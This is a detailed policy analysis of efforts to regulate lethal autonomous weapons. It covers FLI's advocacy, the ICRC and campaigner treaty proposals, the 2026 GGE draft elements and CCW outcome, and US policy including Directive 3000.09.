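FLI does not oppose pauses in principle. An FLI open letter in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people, lasting until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because this prohibition has conditions for lifting it, it is close to a moratorium and resembles what Heyns proposed for weapons.

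For weapons, by contrast, FLI mentions a moratorium only when reporting other people's positions. The guide records Heyns's call for national moratoria and Russia's rejection of any "moratorium on development", and does not endorse or criticise either. FLI does not explain why it treats weapons and superintelligence differently. A likely reason is that research might one day show a superintelligent system to be safe, whereas no research would remove FLI's objection to machines that decide to kill people. This would fit the moral language of the 2018 pledge, but it fits the 2015 letter less well, because a moratorium that held could also have prevented the arms race its signatories feared.

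### Geneva or New York

In 2024 FLI called the General Assembly "the most probable forum" for a binding instrument. The guide gives three objections to the CCW: many UN members do not belong to it, its discussions are confined to the law of war, and its consensus rule lets a few states block progress. FLI adds that opponents use each new CCW mandate as a reason to keep talking. Munro and Hehir reported that a fifth of the states attending the UN's two days of talks in New York in May 2025 were outside the CCW. They called the meeting a hard-fought victory because it took away the veto that opponents have in Geneva.

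FLI nevertheless returned to supporting talks in Geneva. On 23 September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and others, according to its announcement, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Speakers asked states to start negotiating at the CCW's review conference in November. Anna Hehir, who runs FLI's work on military AI, argued that they should because states had already agreed on a draft text by consensus. More than 70 states had also said they were willing to negotiate. In their joint appeal that August, the UN and the ICRC had said that the conference "offers the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. FLI's choice was probably tactical, since its announcement doesn't withdraw its earlier criticism of the consensus rule.

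The bet failed when the conference produced another round of expert talks instead of treaty negotiations, which Jurist attributes to American and Russian opposition. FLI had warned of much the same outcome in 2024. In FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark calls the result "an empty agreement" and urges frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He does not name the General Assembly, but he almost certainly means it.

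### Weapons as an early test for AI

Most campaigners want a treaty because of what the weapons would do. FLI has a further reason, which concerns AI in general. Jones sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI will not be safe unless governments make rules for it. Technical research is not enough, and nor are the voluntary ethical principles that several bodies have published.
2. Early decisions shape later ones, so the first hard cases matter more than their size suggests.
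3. Autonomous weapons are a first hard case. They force governments to decide whether a person must make the gravest decisions, and they tempt rival states into a race.
4. If governments let an algorithm decide to kill, they will struggle to insist on human responsibility in subtler matters, such as court rulings and medical care.
5. If they cannot avoid a race in these weapons, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they would avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In that race the winner might take everything.

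The point about courts and medicine is easier to check, and it looks weak. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some that courts use, but exempts military systems. European governments were therefore able to regulate AI in courts without first agreeing on a rule about its use in killing.

The point about AGI is stronger because the same governments would be negotiating with some of the same motives. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds that great powers resist limits on these weapons to protect innovation, military advantage and their status. A government with those priorities has at least as much reason to resist limits on the most advanced AI.

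But the two problems differ in ways that weaken the prediction. FLI says autonomous weapons are hard to contain because anyone can make them from cheap parts. The most advanced AI models need scarce chips and enormous data centres, which a handful of companies control. An agreement on these models would involve fewer parties, and inspectors could count the data centres. States that fail to control autonomous weapons might still manage to control advanced AI, which is the easier problem.

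Self-interest also works differently, because a state that builds an AI it cannot control endangers itself, whereas it expects a better weapon to harm its enemy. Some developers already seem to see it that way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and two chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could help to slow development when needed, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. The big military powers have made no comparable request about weapons. However, these are only requests for the means to slow down, and the companies are still racing each other.

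Politicians have also begun to treat the subjects separately. In the week of FLI's forum on weapons, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In FLI's response, *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. That caution is sensible, given that governments have been expressing concern about autonomous weapons since 2013.

There is little historical evidence to support FLI either. The CCW's parties adopted a ban on blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, but under the same rule they have failed to agree on autonomous weapons since 2014. If success with one weapon did not predict the outcome for another in the same forum, it is a poor guide to the outcome for a different technology in a different forum. The main countries involved also differ. The United States and Russia were the main opponents in November 2026, but the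 leading competitors in AI are the United States and China, and China says it would support a treaty on some autonomous weapons.

The deadlock in Geneva is decent evidence that the United States will not accept binding limits on a useful military technology from a UN body. It is only modest evidence about AGI, and "nearly impossible to see" is far too strong.

A treaty might also not be enough to pass the test. In 2020 Jones wanted one that included a critical mass of the leading AI countries, which the argument needs, but since 2024 FLI has been willing to start without some of them. A treaty that some rivals had not joined might still keep weapons away from armed groups, but it would provide little evidence of whether rivals in AI can restrain each other.

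### How FLI answers objections

The guide briefly answers arguments that diplomats are likely to hear, including the claim that states must agree on a definition before they negotiate. FLI replies that talks on the treaty banning cluster munitions began without a definition and settled on one at the end, and it accuses some governments of using the issue as a red herring. CNAS argued in 2015 that agreement on a definition should come first. FLI is right that talks can begin without a definition, but the cluster munitions treaty did need one in the end. FLI's own wording has shifted from weapons that lack "meaningful human control" in 2020 to weapons that act "without human control" in 2024, and a supervised Phalanx might fit one description but not the other.

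FLI rejects the objection that relations between the great powers are too bad for a treaty, noting that states agreed on the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War. Tegmark made the same point in November 2026. The examples show that hostility need not prevent a treaty. But Washington and Moscow wanted both of those treaties, and FLI would have to show that they have a similar interest in one on autonomous weapons.

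Another objection is that a treaty would achieve nothing if the countries using the weapons stayed out. FLI replies that the United States, Russia and China have not ratified the landmine treaty but have adopted policies that limit their use or production of anti-personnel mines. It adds that a regional treaty could help keep autonomous weapons from armed groups, and that the United States and China could informally agree to respect the treaty's core principles. Germany and the Netherlands, which FLI says have had some involvement in producing or using the weapons, already support binding rules.

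FLI is less convincing when it responds to the claim that autonomous weapons would spare civilians. It points to the dangers of mass destruction and accidental escalation, which are serious but do not show that a well-tested weapon would kill more bystanders than a frightened soldier. It concedes that the weapons may eventually follow the law better, after a period of unlawful attacks, but argues that a machine that is good at telling people apart would also be good at genocide. That is a reason to fear such weapons in the wrong hands, but it does not answer a government that trusts itself to use them responsibly.

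### Mistakes and soft numbers in the guide

FLI wrote the guide for diplomats who are new to the subject and may repeat its errors. The guide's timeline puts the CCW's sixth review conference in December 2022, but one of its own endnotes shows that the conference took place in December 2021. The earlier date also fits the five-year cycle between the conferences of 2016 and 2026. FLI presents the regional meetings that began in Costa Rica in February 2023 as a response to the failed conference. The wrong date makes it look as if governments responded within two months, when they took fourteen.

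FLI also says the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. That was the vote on a draft in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The guide's claim that 30 states spoke against the weapons in the Human Rights Council in 2013, "many calling for a ban", is also doubtful. Article 36 counted 24 states in that year's debate, and most of them did not come close to calling for a ban.

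FLI cites Autonomous Weapons Watch, its database of systems that companies are developing and selling, as evidence that the weapons exist. The database shows what is on the market but cannot show how armies use it. Munro and Hehir acknowledge that outsiders cannot fully know how much autonomy a military allowed in an attack unless the military confirms it. FLI accordingly called independently verified accounts "limited" in 2024. Tegmark was much less careful in November 2026, when he said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians" without citing a case.

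The guide's most quoted figure is its count of 119 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, with 10 opposed and 59 undeclared. These add up to 188, five short of the UN's membership. FLI counts China as a supporter, although China wants to prohibit only "fully autonomous" weapons, and only "if and when conditions are ripe". It also counts Türkiye, based on a statement that calls weapons without meaningful human control undesirable and contrary to international humanitarian law but does not mention a treaty. Because the count includes states like these, 119 is better read as the number of governments that have said something favourable than as the number ready to negotiate.

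In April 2026 Munro and Hehir counted 130 states that supported a treaty in their national positions, but only a little over 70 willing to begin negotiations on the experts' draft. The campaigners' count during the November conference was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. FLI had told diplomats in 2024 that agreement no longer seemed to be a question of "if but rather when". By FLI's own count, 11 more states had come out in favour by 2026, but the conference did not open negotiations.

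## The treaty proposed by the Red Cross, campaigners and the UN Secretary-General

The ICRC largely designed the two-tier treaty that FLI now supports. The ICRC proposed it in 2021, and the Secretary-General, Stop Killer Robots and many governments have since backed versions of it. These versions differ over what to ban and whether the rules should apply to police as well as armies.

### The two bans

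The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander has to predict those effects before an attack to judge whether it will be lawful, and investigators need an explanation afterwards if the weapon hits the wrong building. Weapons that keep learning in the field are the clearest case, because their software may have changed since engineers tested it. Gunners cannot say exactly where each shell will land, and the ICRC has not said how much more uncertainty than that "sufficiently" would allow.

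This ban overlaps with existing law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links predictability to the rule against indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so a government can reasonably argue that unpredictable weapons are already illegal. A treaty would add a common test for how predictable weapons need to be, which each state now decides for itself.

The other ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, would be new law. The ICRC has drafted a clause that would prohibit states from developing and using any lethal autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The clause would cover a sentry gun that fires at human shapes and a drone that searches for men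 with rifles, but not a drone that searches for tanks, even though it would probably kill the crew. Because the clause applies to weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way, an army could not evade it by loading an anti-tank drone with the profile of a person. The clause does not mention producing, stockpiling or selling the weapons, which is a strange omission in a ban modelled on the landmine treaty.

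The ICRC's main reason is that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat situations in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because they would have to recognise both civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, and it fears that armed groups and abusive governments will acquire or modify them. Better sensors might one day solve the first problem, but they would make the other two worse, since a weapon that reliably finds people is more attractive to a secret police force.

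### Limits on the weapons that remain

Under the ICRC's second tier, armies could use other autonomous weapons within these limits:

- The weapons could attack only objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles.
- Users would have to restrict how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make.
- Users would have to keep the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects.
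- A person would have to supervise each weapon and be able to intervene or switch it off in time.

The limit on targets would allow attacks only on objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. IHL also allows attacks on objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, but their status can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are using it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The limits on time and area reduce the same risk, because the commander's information gets older the longer a weapon searches.

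Armies already tend to keep to most of these limits, so the second tier would require few changes to older systems such as naval missile defences. It would affect newer systems far more, above all loitering munitions that search for targets in or near towns.

Some campaigners want a stricter standard of control. ICRAC (2024), a committee of specialists in robotics, law and ethics, endorses the ICRC's two tiers but says that the people using a weapon should have full awareness of the target area at the time of each attack. They should also have enough time and knowledge to suspend the attack. ICRAC admits that this is impossible for many autonomous weapons. A ship's gun that has a few seconds to stop a missile would probably not meet the standard, although the ICRC would allow missiles as targets. ICRAC would have to relax the standard for such defences or accept that its second tier bans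 some of them.

### Where the campaigners and Guterres differ from the ICRC

In its submission for the Secretary-General's 2024 report, Human Rights Watch wanted the treaty to cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data. Most of these weapons would be regulated rather than banned. The broad scope is meant to keep the treaty useful as technology changes and to ensure that every system is reviewed.

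Besides the specific bans and limits, Human Rights Watch wants a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It says such control consists of understanding how the system works, technical qualities such as reliability, and restrictions on where and for how long the weapon operates. A general obligation would cover weapons that the drafters did not foresee, but it is easier to dispute because a government can always say that its own control is meaningful. The ICRC's limits are less ambitious and would be simpler to apply.

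The campaigners want a broader ban on weapons that target people than the ICRC proposes. Human Rights Watch would prohibit production as well as development and use, and would apply the ban "under any circumstances", in peace as well as war. This ban is the main addition Stop Killer Robots seeks in negotiations.

António Guterres's position is less clear. According to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024), his August 2024 report drew on the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. It called for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate "without human control or oversight" and that nobody could use lawfully under IHL. Taken literally, the ban would cover only weapons that meet both conditions, and any weapon that meets the second is already unlawful. Guterres may have meant two separate groups of weapons, but a treaty would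 need to make that clear.

In the same report he called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed", but the prohibition he proposed does not mention weapons that target people. A supervised sentry gun would cross that line yet might still be legal under his treaty. Campaigners can fairly quote him in support of their ban, but the wording of his recommendation is closer to what cautious governments already accept. Stop Killer Robots found that 47 states supported some form of prohibition or regulation in their submissions to the report, which is a much weaker commitment than supporting a ban on targeting people.

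The sharpest difference concerns policing. In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger, but human rights law allows police to use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could not tell when a person is not really a threat, or talk someone into giving up, and that people would be less likely to surrender to it. An autonomous weapon could therefore be lawful in war but unlawful in policing.

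ICRAC wants the treaty to cover police and border forces explicitly. The ICRC uses human rights law to argue for banning anti-personnel weapons altogether, which would cover those forces without a separate chapter on policing. That is probably more practical for a weapons treaty, but it works only if the final text keeps the ban. The prohibition Guterres proposed refers to IHL alone, and ICRAC has warned that a new protocol to the CCW would have the same defect.

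### Human dignity

The argument from dignity is meant to apply even to a weapon that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, whereas an argument from risk is weaker if the weapons improve.

Stop Killer Robots (2025) argued in a statement to the GGE in March that intentionally killing a person requires a moral as well as a legal justification. It said that giving one requires understanding what it means to have a life and to end it, which no machine does, so a human must make the decision. ICRAC had made the same argument in nearly the same words the year before. It also addressed the reply that a commander can take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. ICRAC says this accountability is necessary but not enough, because somebody must also have recognised the victim as a human being and reflected on the reasons for killing, and writing the software in advance does not meet that requirement.

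Human Rights Watch adds that an autonomous weapon reduces its victims to data such as weight, heat or sound. It quotes Heyns, who told a CCW meeting in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people would "reduce those humans to objects". On this view, using such a weapon wrongs the target, even if the target is a soldier whom the other side may lawfully kill.

The argument is strong against a weapon that roams a city searching for people. However, gunners who shell a trench do not reflect on the individuals in it either, and few people think artillery violates human dignity for that reason. Campaigners can answer that someone at least chose to shell that trench at that moment. But someone also chooses to activate an autonomous weapon in a particular place, with a particular target profile, so the difference is one of degree.

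The other weakness of the dignity argument is that it does not fit the treaty, which treats people and objects differently as targets. An autonomous missile that selects a warship will kill the sailors aboard without recognising any of them. If it violates human dignity for a machine to select people for death, this should violate it too. The ICRC's legal argument explains the distinction much better, because a ship remains a lawful target for as long as the war lasts, while a soldier may stop being a lawful target in a second. Campaigners would do well to use dignity as a reason for caution and the law to decide which weapons to ban.

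### Public conscience

Human Rights Watch also appeals to the Martens Clause and its two standards, humanity and public conscience. It argues that the standard of humanity requires compassion and respect for life, which an inanimate object cannot show. As evidence of public conscience, it cites the thousands of scientists and AI experts, more than 24 Nobel Peace laureates and more than 160 religious leaders and organisations who have demanded a ban.

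The signatories chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of the public. Their signatures show that many people who have thought about the subject object strongly, but not what most people think or whether opinion would change if voters came to believe that the weapons would save their own soldiers.

The clause also probably does not make the weapons illegal by itself. Human Rights Watch's favourite precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, suggests that it does not. Public revulsion helped to bring about that ban, but governments still negotiated a protocol in 1995 to make it law. The clause is better understood as a reason to write new rules than as a substitute for them. A GGE draft of December 2025 repeated the clause's wording without drawing any prohibition from it.

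### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The closest thing to a draft treaty is the non-binding set of "elements of an instrument" in the GGE's final report. The group, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, spent 30 days in formal meetings on the text over three years. It adopted the report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026, though delegates finished in the early hours of the next day after the chair proposed stopping the clock.

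**Which weapons it covers.** The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system met the definition even if a person had set the parameters of the target, or if a particular use damaged only objects. The final version keeps this approach. According to the UN transcript, the chair stated for the record just before the adoption that the test is what a system "is capable of" doing. Its designer's purpose is irrelevant, and the group had rejected proposals to base the definition on purpose or primary function. Under those proposals, a manufacturer could have avoided the definition by describing almost any weapon as mainly something else.

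The main argument was over an exception for weapons sent against a specific target, or group of targets, that people have already chosen. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from early in the final session, Ireland called the exception a loophole because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable as the weapon travels further and searches for longer. Bangladesh objected that a "specific group of targets" might allow the system to pick individual victims from a broad category, and preferred "a group of specific targets". The chair kept the first wording but recorded an understanding that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A class of objects from which the system makes its own selection does not qualify. This reading is sensible,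 though it would be safer in the text than in the chair's remarks.

South Korea also wanted to add "with lethal force" to the main definition. Earlier in the same meeting, Panama had rejected limiting the definition to weapons that kill. It said "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death.

**What it prohibits.** The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons that:

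- cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL;
- have effects in attack that users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires in the circumstances;
- make civilians or civilian objects the object of attack.

The chair did not list these prohibitions among his main changes when he presented a revised draft on 3 September, and the final report still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. The second prohibition is the closest in the text to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but all three forbid things that are already illegal with any weapon.

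The restrictions in the December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, users would limit its targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and the system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Operators would be able to deactivate it, or it would disable itself. Other paragraphs covered legal reviews, realistic testing, training, biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. This second tier is softer than the first because the draft mostly said that states "should" take these measures.

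The final text still requires control and human judgement and describes how people are to exercise them. However, the word order may matter, because it leaves room to argue that a machine could supply the control. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the lawyer Bonnie Docherty asked states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Türkiye's delegate and the chair later spoke of "control and human judgment". The word "meaningful" had also disappeared, and a side event in Geneva that week, listed by UNODA (2026), had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

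### What the drafters took out

The text became weaker in stages. Under the December draft, states were to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". By July 2026 the restriction on targets had been removed. The ICRC asked for a stronger version of it, which would limit targets to objects that are military by nature.

On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It was one of the few paragraphs that would have applied long before anyone fired a weapon. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair thought "should" would weaken obligations that already exist. His explanation is in that day's transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Brazil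 and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted.

More went in the last two days. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists these changes in the final version:

- It no longer refers to the design and development of weapons.
- It no longer refers to ethical considerations.
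- It drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.
- It refers only to IHL, where earlier wording covered international law more broadly.

When the chair presented the report a week later, he described the last point differently, as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting. That phrase could include some human rights law, which still applies during war. Under either description, the text does not cover police use in peacetime.

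The most damaging of these cuts removed the requirement for predictability and explainability. The December draft had not used those words, but the July draft required both, and the ICRC considered the requirement essential. On 3 September the chair was still trying to keep it by clarifying the terms. He later described its replacement as a requirement that people *can* understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. An army could meet that with good test results and a manual, even if nobody could explain why the weapon had selected a particular target.

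Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. Austria complained more diplomatically that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. On 3 September the US delegate had presented his remaining concerns as technical, saying that the text should state existing law accurately and make clear which parts were not law. That is a reasonable legal request, but it does not explain why the final text omits ethics, since nobody would mistake ethics for a legal rule.

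### How far the agreed text meets the campaigners' demands

The text has the structure the campaigners wanted, with prohibitions, regulations and an acknowledgement that humans must be involved, but very little in it would forbid weapons that are now lawful. It does not include the ICRC's proposed clause or a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which was the campaigners' most important demand.

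| Position | Weapons that target people | Human control | Policing and human rights law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Ban on development and use | Specific limits on use, with supervision | Police use is one reason for the ban |
| Stop Killer Robots | Ban | Meaningful control over all use of force | Wants negotiators to take up rights concerns |
| Human Rights Watch | Ban on development, production and use | General duty of meaningful control | Ban applies in peace and war |
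| Secretary-General, 2024 | A "moral line", but no separate ban | Ban on weapons without control or oversight | Proposed ban mentions only IHL |
| GGE, September 2026 | No ban | Control and human judgement to comply with the law | Not covered in peacetime |

Campaigners think that killing in itself requires human control, whereas the GGE treats control as a means of complying with IHL. A government could therefore argue that a weapon which reliably complies with IHL needs less human control. Stop Killer Robots had warned in August that the focus on legal compliance risked playing down the wider importance of control.

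At least one government, Türkiye, denies that the text adds anything new. Before the adoption, it put on record that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has, and that the terms "control" and "human judgement" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Türkiye also said that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. This is one state's interpretation, but the text is non-binding and nothing in it prevents that reading.

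Campaigners knowingly accepted the omissions. Docherty told the GGE that the ban on targeting people and references to human rights law "can wait for negotiations", and the ICRC also called the July draft a strong enough basis to begin negotiating. The risk was reasonable, because a treaty conference could have added provisions that the experts would not include. But the November conference did not open negotiations, so campaigners must now seek the ban on targeting people from the GGE, which left it out of the draft.

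### What the proposals leave thin

None of the proposals gives much detail on how to check compliance. Human Rights Watch suggests that reporting requirements and "verification and compliance mechanisms" may be useful, but doesn't describe any. The GGE's December draft encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Inspectors might need that code and data, since two drones that look identical can have very different software.

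There is no plan for a standing body either. Human Rights Watch wants the states that join to meet regularly, so they could review the treaty and identify gaps. Diplomats meeting once a year would struggle to keep up with weapons that change with each software update. The Holy See has proposed a more ambitious AI organisation, but the ICRC and the campaigners don't include it in their design.

The proposals discuss companies mainly as offenders whom governments should punish. The ICRC wants states to use penal sanctions against prohibited activity by anyone under their jurisdiction, and Human Rights Watch agrees. Such sanctions might deter a firm from building a banned weapon, but it is less clear how they would apply to a firm that sells general-purpose image recognition to a customer who puts it in one. Human Rights Watch describes the obstacles to holding manufacturers liable in civil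 law, but its list of treaty elements includes nothing to remove them.

The proposals also do not specify how many states must join before the treaty takes effect, or whether any of them must be major producers. If the treaty were a CCW protocol, the convention's rules would bring it into force six months after 20 states had consented to it. Twenty willing states would be easy to find, but they might include none of the countries that make the most advanced weapons. A higher threshold, or one that named particular countries, would give the treaty more weight at the start but would let those countries delay it indefinitely.

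## Why military powers oppose a binding pause or treaty

At the November 2026 conference, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. India has also resisted a treaty for years. All four governments consider existing law adequate and have weapons programmes or ambitions that a treaty might constrain. Their other reasons differ, and campaigners tend to understate the strength of some of them.

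### The American case

Christopher Ford, then the senior State Department official for nonproliferation, gave the fullest American argument against a ban in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020). He began with weapons that already react without human input. Sea mines can detect the sound of an enemy submarine, and some shells scan the ground for the shape of a tank's turret as they fall. Ford wrote that "the sky hardly fell" when armed forces adopted these weapons.

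Ford also doubted that human control is as simple as it sounds. A fighter pilot decides when to fire, but often at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies on software that merges and interprets signals from radar and other sensors, and cannot check most of what it does. Ford concluded that people's judgement when they develop and deploy a weapon may matter more for obeying the law than their control at the moment it fires. This is a good objection to requiring a person to decide each time a weapon fires. It has less force against the ICRC's proposed limits on targets, time and area, because users would also mostly set those in advance.

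Ford then asked critics to consider where armies would use the weapons. His examples were a tank battle in a desert, air combat over a front line, defence against ballistic missiles, and underwater vehicles fighting each other. In each case, the target is a machine and few if any civilians are nearby. The ICRC would permit many of these uses under supervision, so Ford's examples are a weak defence of weapons that search for individual people.

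The United States opposes a pause partly on humanitarian grounds, arguing that autonomy can save civilians. A US paper of March 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), argued that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If that is right, a pause would also harm civilians. Ford added that testing should settle whether machines make correct decisions in battle, and that campaigners had asserted the answer without it.

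He knew of no persuasive evidence that weapons reviews cannot deal with autonomy. The United States reviews its weapons before deploying them and redesigns or drops those that fail. One of the main safeguards in existing law is the requirement to conduct such reviews, which is set out in a treaty called Additional Protocol I. The United States, Israel and India consider existing law sufficient, but none of them has ratified the treaty. American reviews therefore rest largely on national policy, which a later administration could change.

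The United States made clear in November that it prefers voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Governments can agree on such norms quickly and revise them as the technology changes, and the norms can include states that would never sign a treaty. Yet Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States stayed away from a UN meeting that June where participants discussed non-binding options, including information exchanges and a voluntary pledge. Its absence gives some reason to doubt its stated preference, because a government that wanted voluntary norms had little to lose by attending.

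### How Directive 3000.09 works

American officials can point to their own rules as evidence that responsible states do not need a treaty. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sets up a procedure for approving weapons:

1. The part of the military that wants the weapon establishes whether it needs senior approval. Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected, do not.
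2. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that it allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within an intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
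3. Engineers test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it.
4. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By then lawyers must have finished their review and operators must have adequate training.
5. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can send it back to the start.

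The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, including those that protect bases, ships and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, but only if they fire at objects. A supervised gun that selected people as targets would need both approvals, so the Pentagon already treats such weapons as more sensitive, though it does not ban them.

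The central requirement of US policy is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US paper explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation. The Congressional Research Service interprets the requirement to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it manually. An officer could assess an area, release a weapon there and let it find its own targets.

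Even a Defense Department official misdescribes the directive in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". This contradicts the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires no operator intervention after activation. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, more accurately told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2012 version works more like a licensing system, though Heyns called it a form of moratorium.

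Nobody outside the government can tell how strict the American review system is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required senior review of any weapon. The military may have built nothing that needed review, or the exemptions may have been generous. Officials have since refused to discuss individual weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Such secrecy is normal, but it means other governments have to take the American safeguards on trust.

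### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 directive remained in force throughout 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of military AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable. The deadline was 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, so they should know if it has.

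A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz was less concerned, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to want weapons that work. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack them but a weaker one in protecting foreign civilians, which is a reason to have written rules.

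Some members of Congress want to put those rules into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would give the directive's review process legal force, require ways for people to intervene in or stop an attack, and create a database of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and neither version comes close to a moratorium.

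The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. An internal memo of 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, sets 1 October 2027 as its start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, many of which will presumably be drones that people control. Even so, by the time the GGE finishes its draft in 2028, the United States should have a four-star headquarters with an interest in what the draft allows.

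### The Political Declaration

The State Department took a similar approach abroad with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A year after the final version appeared in November 2023, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. They agree to use military AI in line with international law, review the legality of new systems, train operators, test systems properly and keep the ability to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration covers all military AI, including software that only advises people, so it is broader than the proposed treaty.

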